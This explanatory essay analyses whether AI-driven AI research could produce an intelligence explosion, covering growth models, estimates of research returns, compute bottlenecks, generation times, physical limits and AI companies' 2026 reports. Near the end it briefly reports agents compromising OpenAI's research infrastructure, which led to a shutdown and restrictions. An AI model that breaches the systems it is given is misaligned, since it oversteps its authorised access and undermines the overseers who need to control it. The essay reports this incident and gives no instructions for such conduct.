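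Training text is already becoming scarce. Genewein and colleagues report that models are growing faster than the supply of new text that would noticeably improve them. Developers can partly replace this text with simulations and with model outputs improved through extra computation. Both methods use more computing power, which is also scarce.

### The growth equation

Economic models of self-improvement describe the balance between growing ability and growing difficulty with a single equation,

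dA/dt = k × A^φ.

A measures capability, k is a constant, and the exponent φ (phi) determines how strongly present capability affects further progress. The table gives the time in years for each doubling, starting from A = 1 with k = 1.

| φ | First doubling | Second | Third | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | The same amount each year |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | In proportion to the square of time |
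| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Exponential |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | Infinite after one year |

If φ is below 1, each doubling of capability takes longer than the last, though growth never stops. If φ is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that the equation gives an infinite value at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In a 2026 analysis of these models, Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to become infinitely capable. Proponents claim only that the curve could fit well for a while before something stops the growth.

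When people do all the research, φ is probably below 1, because ideas get harder to find. Automation can raise it. Suppose A measures how efficiently software uses computing power, so that a fixed set of chips can run a number of AI researchers proportional to A. Suppose also that the rate of progress is proportional to A^0.5 times the number of researchers to the power 0.7, where the 0.7 is below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. With a fixed human workforce, φ is 0.5. With AI researchers, the two exponents add up, so φ is 1.2 and growth becomes explosive. Ord points out that this explosion comes from more researchers, not more intelligent ones. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

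As ideas get harder to find, research can require many more people. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They also estimate that effective computing power for AI grows about tenfold a year, from better chips (1.5 times), higher spending (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). At that rate, it would take little more than a year to be able to run 18 times as many AI researchers, or about two years without the extra spending. However, they acknowledge that adding researchers does not bring more experiments.

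### How quickly does software research get harder?

Eth and Davidson (2025) tried to estimate whether growth would be explosive once AI could do all AI research. In their paper, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, they assumed that hardware stays fixed and only software improves.

Their simplest example has one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. The table shows what happens next if each doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before, and if it requires 1.5 times as many.

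| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (1.5 times) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows. In the second, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the equation reaches infinity after 8 months. The boundary between the two cases is where the number of papers needed doubles each time.

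Eth and Davidson use r for the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the growth equation, φ = 2 − 1/r if the amount of research done each month is proportional to A.

The research group Epoch estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raised these figures to roughly 1 to 4 because the estimates leave out gains from later stages of training and from entirely new abilities. They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while hardware was also improving.

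That final range corresponds to values of φ from 0, which gives steady linear growth, to 1.5, which gives a singularity. It reflects judgement more than measurement, since both adjustments are rough. The image-recognition estimate is also imperfect because it measures research effort by the number of people who published papers, and because it concerns the cost of training a model, whereas the argument depends on the cost of running one. Eth and Davidson put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stayed fixed and society did not intervene.

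Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold in the first 10 months. Over one or two years, the starting speed can therefore matter as much as whether growth is eventually explosive.

### Can researchers replace computing power?

With hardware fixed, a growing population of AI researchers would have to share the same chips for experiments. Eth and Davidson give several reasons why this might not stop progress. More efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. For instance, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. Abundant AI labour could find mistakes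 before an experiment starts, stop unpromising runs early and analyse every result thoroughly. Researchers could also concentrate on improving prompts and tools, which take little computing to test.

The first two replies are weaker if useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. Eth and Davidson concede that once the leading system is far larger than GPT-3, experiments on models the size of GPT-3 may reveal little about it. They also note that past researchers could look for new algorithms each time hardware reached a new scale. With hardware fixed, researchers would have to keep searching at a scale where they had already found the easy improvements.

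In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from leading AI companies and got opposite answers from two specifications. In their baseline, computing power and research labour can replace each other. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading models, they are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

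A standard economic formula shows how much depends on the answer. Let research output be

(½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where L is labour, C is computing power and ρ (rho) measures how easily one replaces the other. Both start at 1, and then labour increases 100-fold while computing power stays the same. If ρ is 0.5, output rises about 30-fold. If ρ is −1, output does not quite double, and no further amount of labour can make it do so. The values of ρ are only illustrations, but they show why two reasonable readings of the same companies' history can imply an explosion or almost no acceleration.

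Expanding the hardware would ease this limit, but slowly. Chip orders and data-centre construction take years, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Moving data can also become a bottleneck. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, chips may spend more time transferring data than calculating, which reduces the benefit of adding more chips.

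### Why the generation time matters

The growth equation assumes continuous improvement, in which each small gain immediately speeds up the search for the next. But a better training method helps only after someone has used it to train a model and put that model to work. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the *generation time* and shows that it matters more than the size of each gain.

If the generation time is fixed, only a finite number of loops can finish before any given date. Each loop adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by that date, however large the gains are. Two imaginary systems, both starting with a capability of 2, show how shrinking loop times change this. System A squares its capability every six months. System B gains only 1 in each loop, but its first loop takes six months and each later loop takes half as long as the one before.

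| Months | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 10.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 12 | 16 | No finite value |
| 24 | 65,536 | – |
| 60 | About 10^308 | – |

System A eventually overtakes every exponential, but its value is finite on every date. System B completes infinitely many loops within a year, so even its tiny gains add up to infinity.

Ord proves that a singularity in this kind of model requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total and that the total gain grows without limit. Generation times can approach zero and still not have a finite total. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a million generations take about 14 years and a trillion take about 28. The total time grows without limit, so infinitely many generations cannot be completed by any date.

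Training a leading model can take months, which could slow self-improvement. Eth and Davidson suggest using some of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run. For example, a 30-fold gain could allow a run that takes a third as long and trains a model with ten times as much effective computing. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, an unlimited number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they would fit into 8 months. Shortening the runs leaves less of each gain for making models more capable.

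Ord thinks it very unlikely that such reductions could continue indefinitely. Some loops are already short, because an agent can rewrite its own prompts and tools in seconds. But these loops improve only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and Ord expects them to run out of improvements if the model stays the same. Designing a better way to pre-train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

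A minimum generation time still allows rapid growth. Suppose capability doubles in every loop, the first loop takes six months, and each later loop takes half as long as the last until it reaches a minimum of one month. The system completes three loops in the first 10.5 months and then one a month. After two years, it has completed 16 loops and improved 65,536-fold. Had every loop taken six months, it would have completed four and improved 16-fold. With shortening loops, growth accelerates at first and then becomes exponential, with capability doubling every month instead of every six. Ord considers it plausible that growth would follow this pattern and then level off when the system reaches some limit on capability.

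Measurements over a limited period cannot show which path a system is on. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, growth would be faster than exponential, but the pattern would not lead to a singularity. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

How fast a system seems to improve also depends on the measure. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially, because Elo is a logarithmic measure of those odds. Some measures can even become infinite after an ordinary improvement. If a system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, although its accuracy has only risen to 100%. Other systems might still do harder tasks, or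 do the same tasks with less computing.

### How far away are the physical limits?

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) roughly estimates how much room for improvement physics leaves. It measures improvement in effective computing power, which counts a tenfold gain in efficiency the same as ten times as many chips. The table gives the estimates in factors of ten, so 2 means a hundredfold improvement.

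| Source of improvement | Factors of ten remaining |
|---|---|
| Software | About 13 |
| Chip technology of the present kind | About 2 |
| Chip technology up to the limit for ordinary computing | About 6 in total |
| Chip production powered by sunlight on Earth | About 5 |
| Chip production powered by the Sun's whole output | About 9 more |

The software figure starts from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. Davidson and colleagues guessed that GPT-6 would need 10^29, which is five factors of ten more. They added another 4 to 12 factors because people spend little of their lives studying and because evolution probably did not find the best learning algorithm. The total is therefore 9 to 17 factors of ten, assuming that a computer operation is about as useful as a brain operation.

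The limit on the energy efficiency of chips has a firmer basis. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, which allows at most 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. If each arithmetic operation takes 10 erasures, the limit is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, and present chips manage about 10^13. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might exceed this limit.

These ceilings are of very little use for predicting the next few years. Thirteen factors of ten are about 43 doublings, which would take three and a half years at one doubling a month and 86 years at one every two years. Even if the estimate for software were too high by a factor of a million, 23 doublings would remain. Experiments, training runs and chip factories could slow progress long before it reached the ceilings.

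### What AI companies reported in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, is the most detailed account of how AI is changing research inside a leading company. By mid-August, AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a member of the research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a chart in which the median rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. He guesses the jump came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

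All these figures measure how much the researchers used AI, not how much progress it brought. The number of experiments per researcher is a closer measure of progress, and in August it was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But available computing power had also grown, so agents may not be the reason for the increase. OpenAI says computing power may become a more important limit as others ease, and it does not expect overall progress to match the rise in agent use.

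The agents also needed help from people, who intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities. OpenAI nevertheless believes it has built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

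Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company's index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. Of the figures that companies published in 2026, this index comes closest to measuring the speed of progress.

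The company's other figures concern code. Huxiu reports that AI made 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind as of September, but only 11.9% of requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The rest involved more human direction, correction or rewriting. Both figures can be true because AI can write nearly all the code while people keep telling it what to change. A request that needed three short instructions counts the same as one that a person largely rewrote, so the second figure does not measure how much human work remains.

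Writing more code with AI does not necessarily speed up research much. Huxiu cites Amdahl's law, under which the steps that cannot be sped up limit the speed of the whole project. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project runs only 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would run only twice as fast.

On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's recent gains. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The statement appears to conflict with the October report, but AI could contribute a great deal to each new model while progress stays on its old trend, if research is getting harder at the same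 time. The situation may also have changed since the earlier data were collected. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement that would distinguish these explanations.

Anthropic's essay on recursive self-improvement describes a similar situation to OpenAI's. According to the summary in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, but choosing which problems to work on remained a bottleneck. Models did little better than chance at this kind of judgement in the TASTE benchmark. Like Google's figure of 91.3%, Anthropic's figure measures who wrote the code, not how quickly the company's models improved.

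Companies and governments can also slow the loop deliberately. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities, and the computing power used for Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed capacity, so the restriction slowed work on Astra more than it slowed research as a whole.

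Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader restriction on 30 November. According to Huxiu, he wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop its successor. In Ord's terms, this would impose a minimum generation time on that loop. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and fewer once training time is added. This would rule out a singularity through that loop, but four generations with a fourfold gain each would still make the models 256 times as capable within a year.
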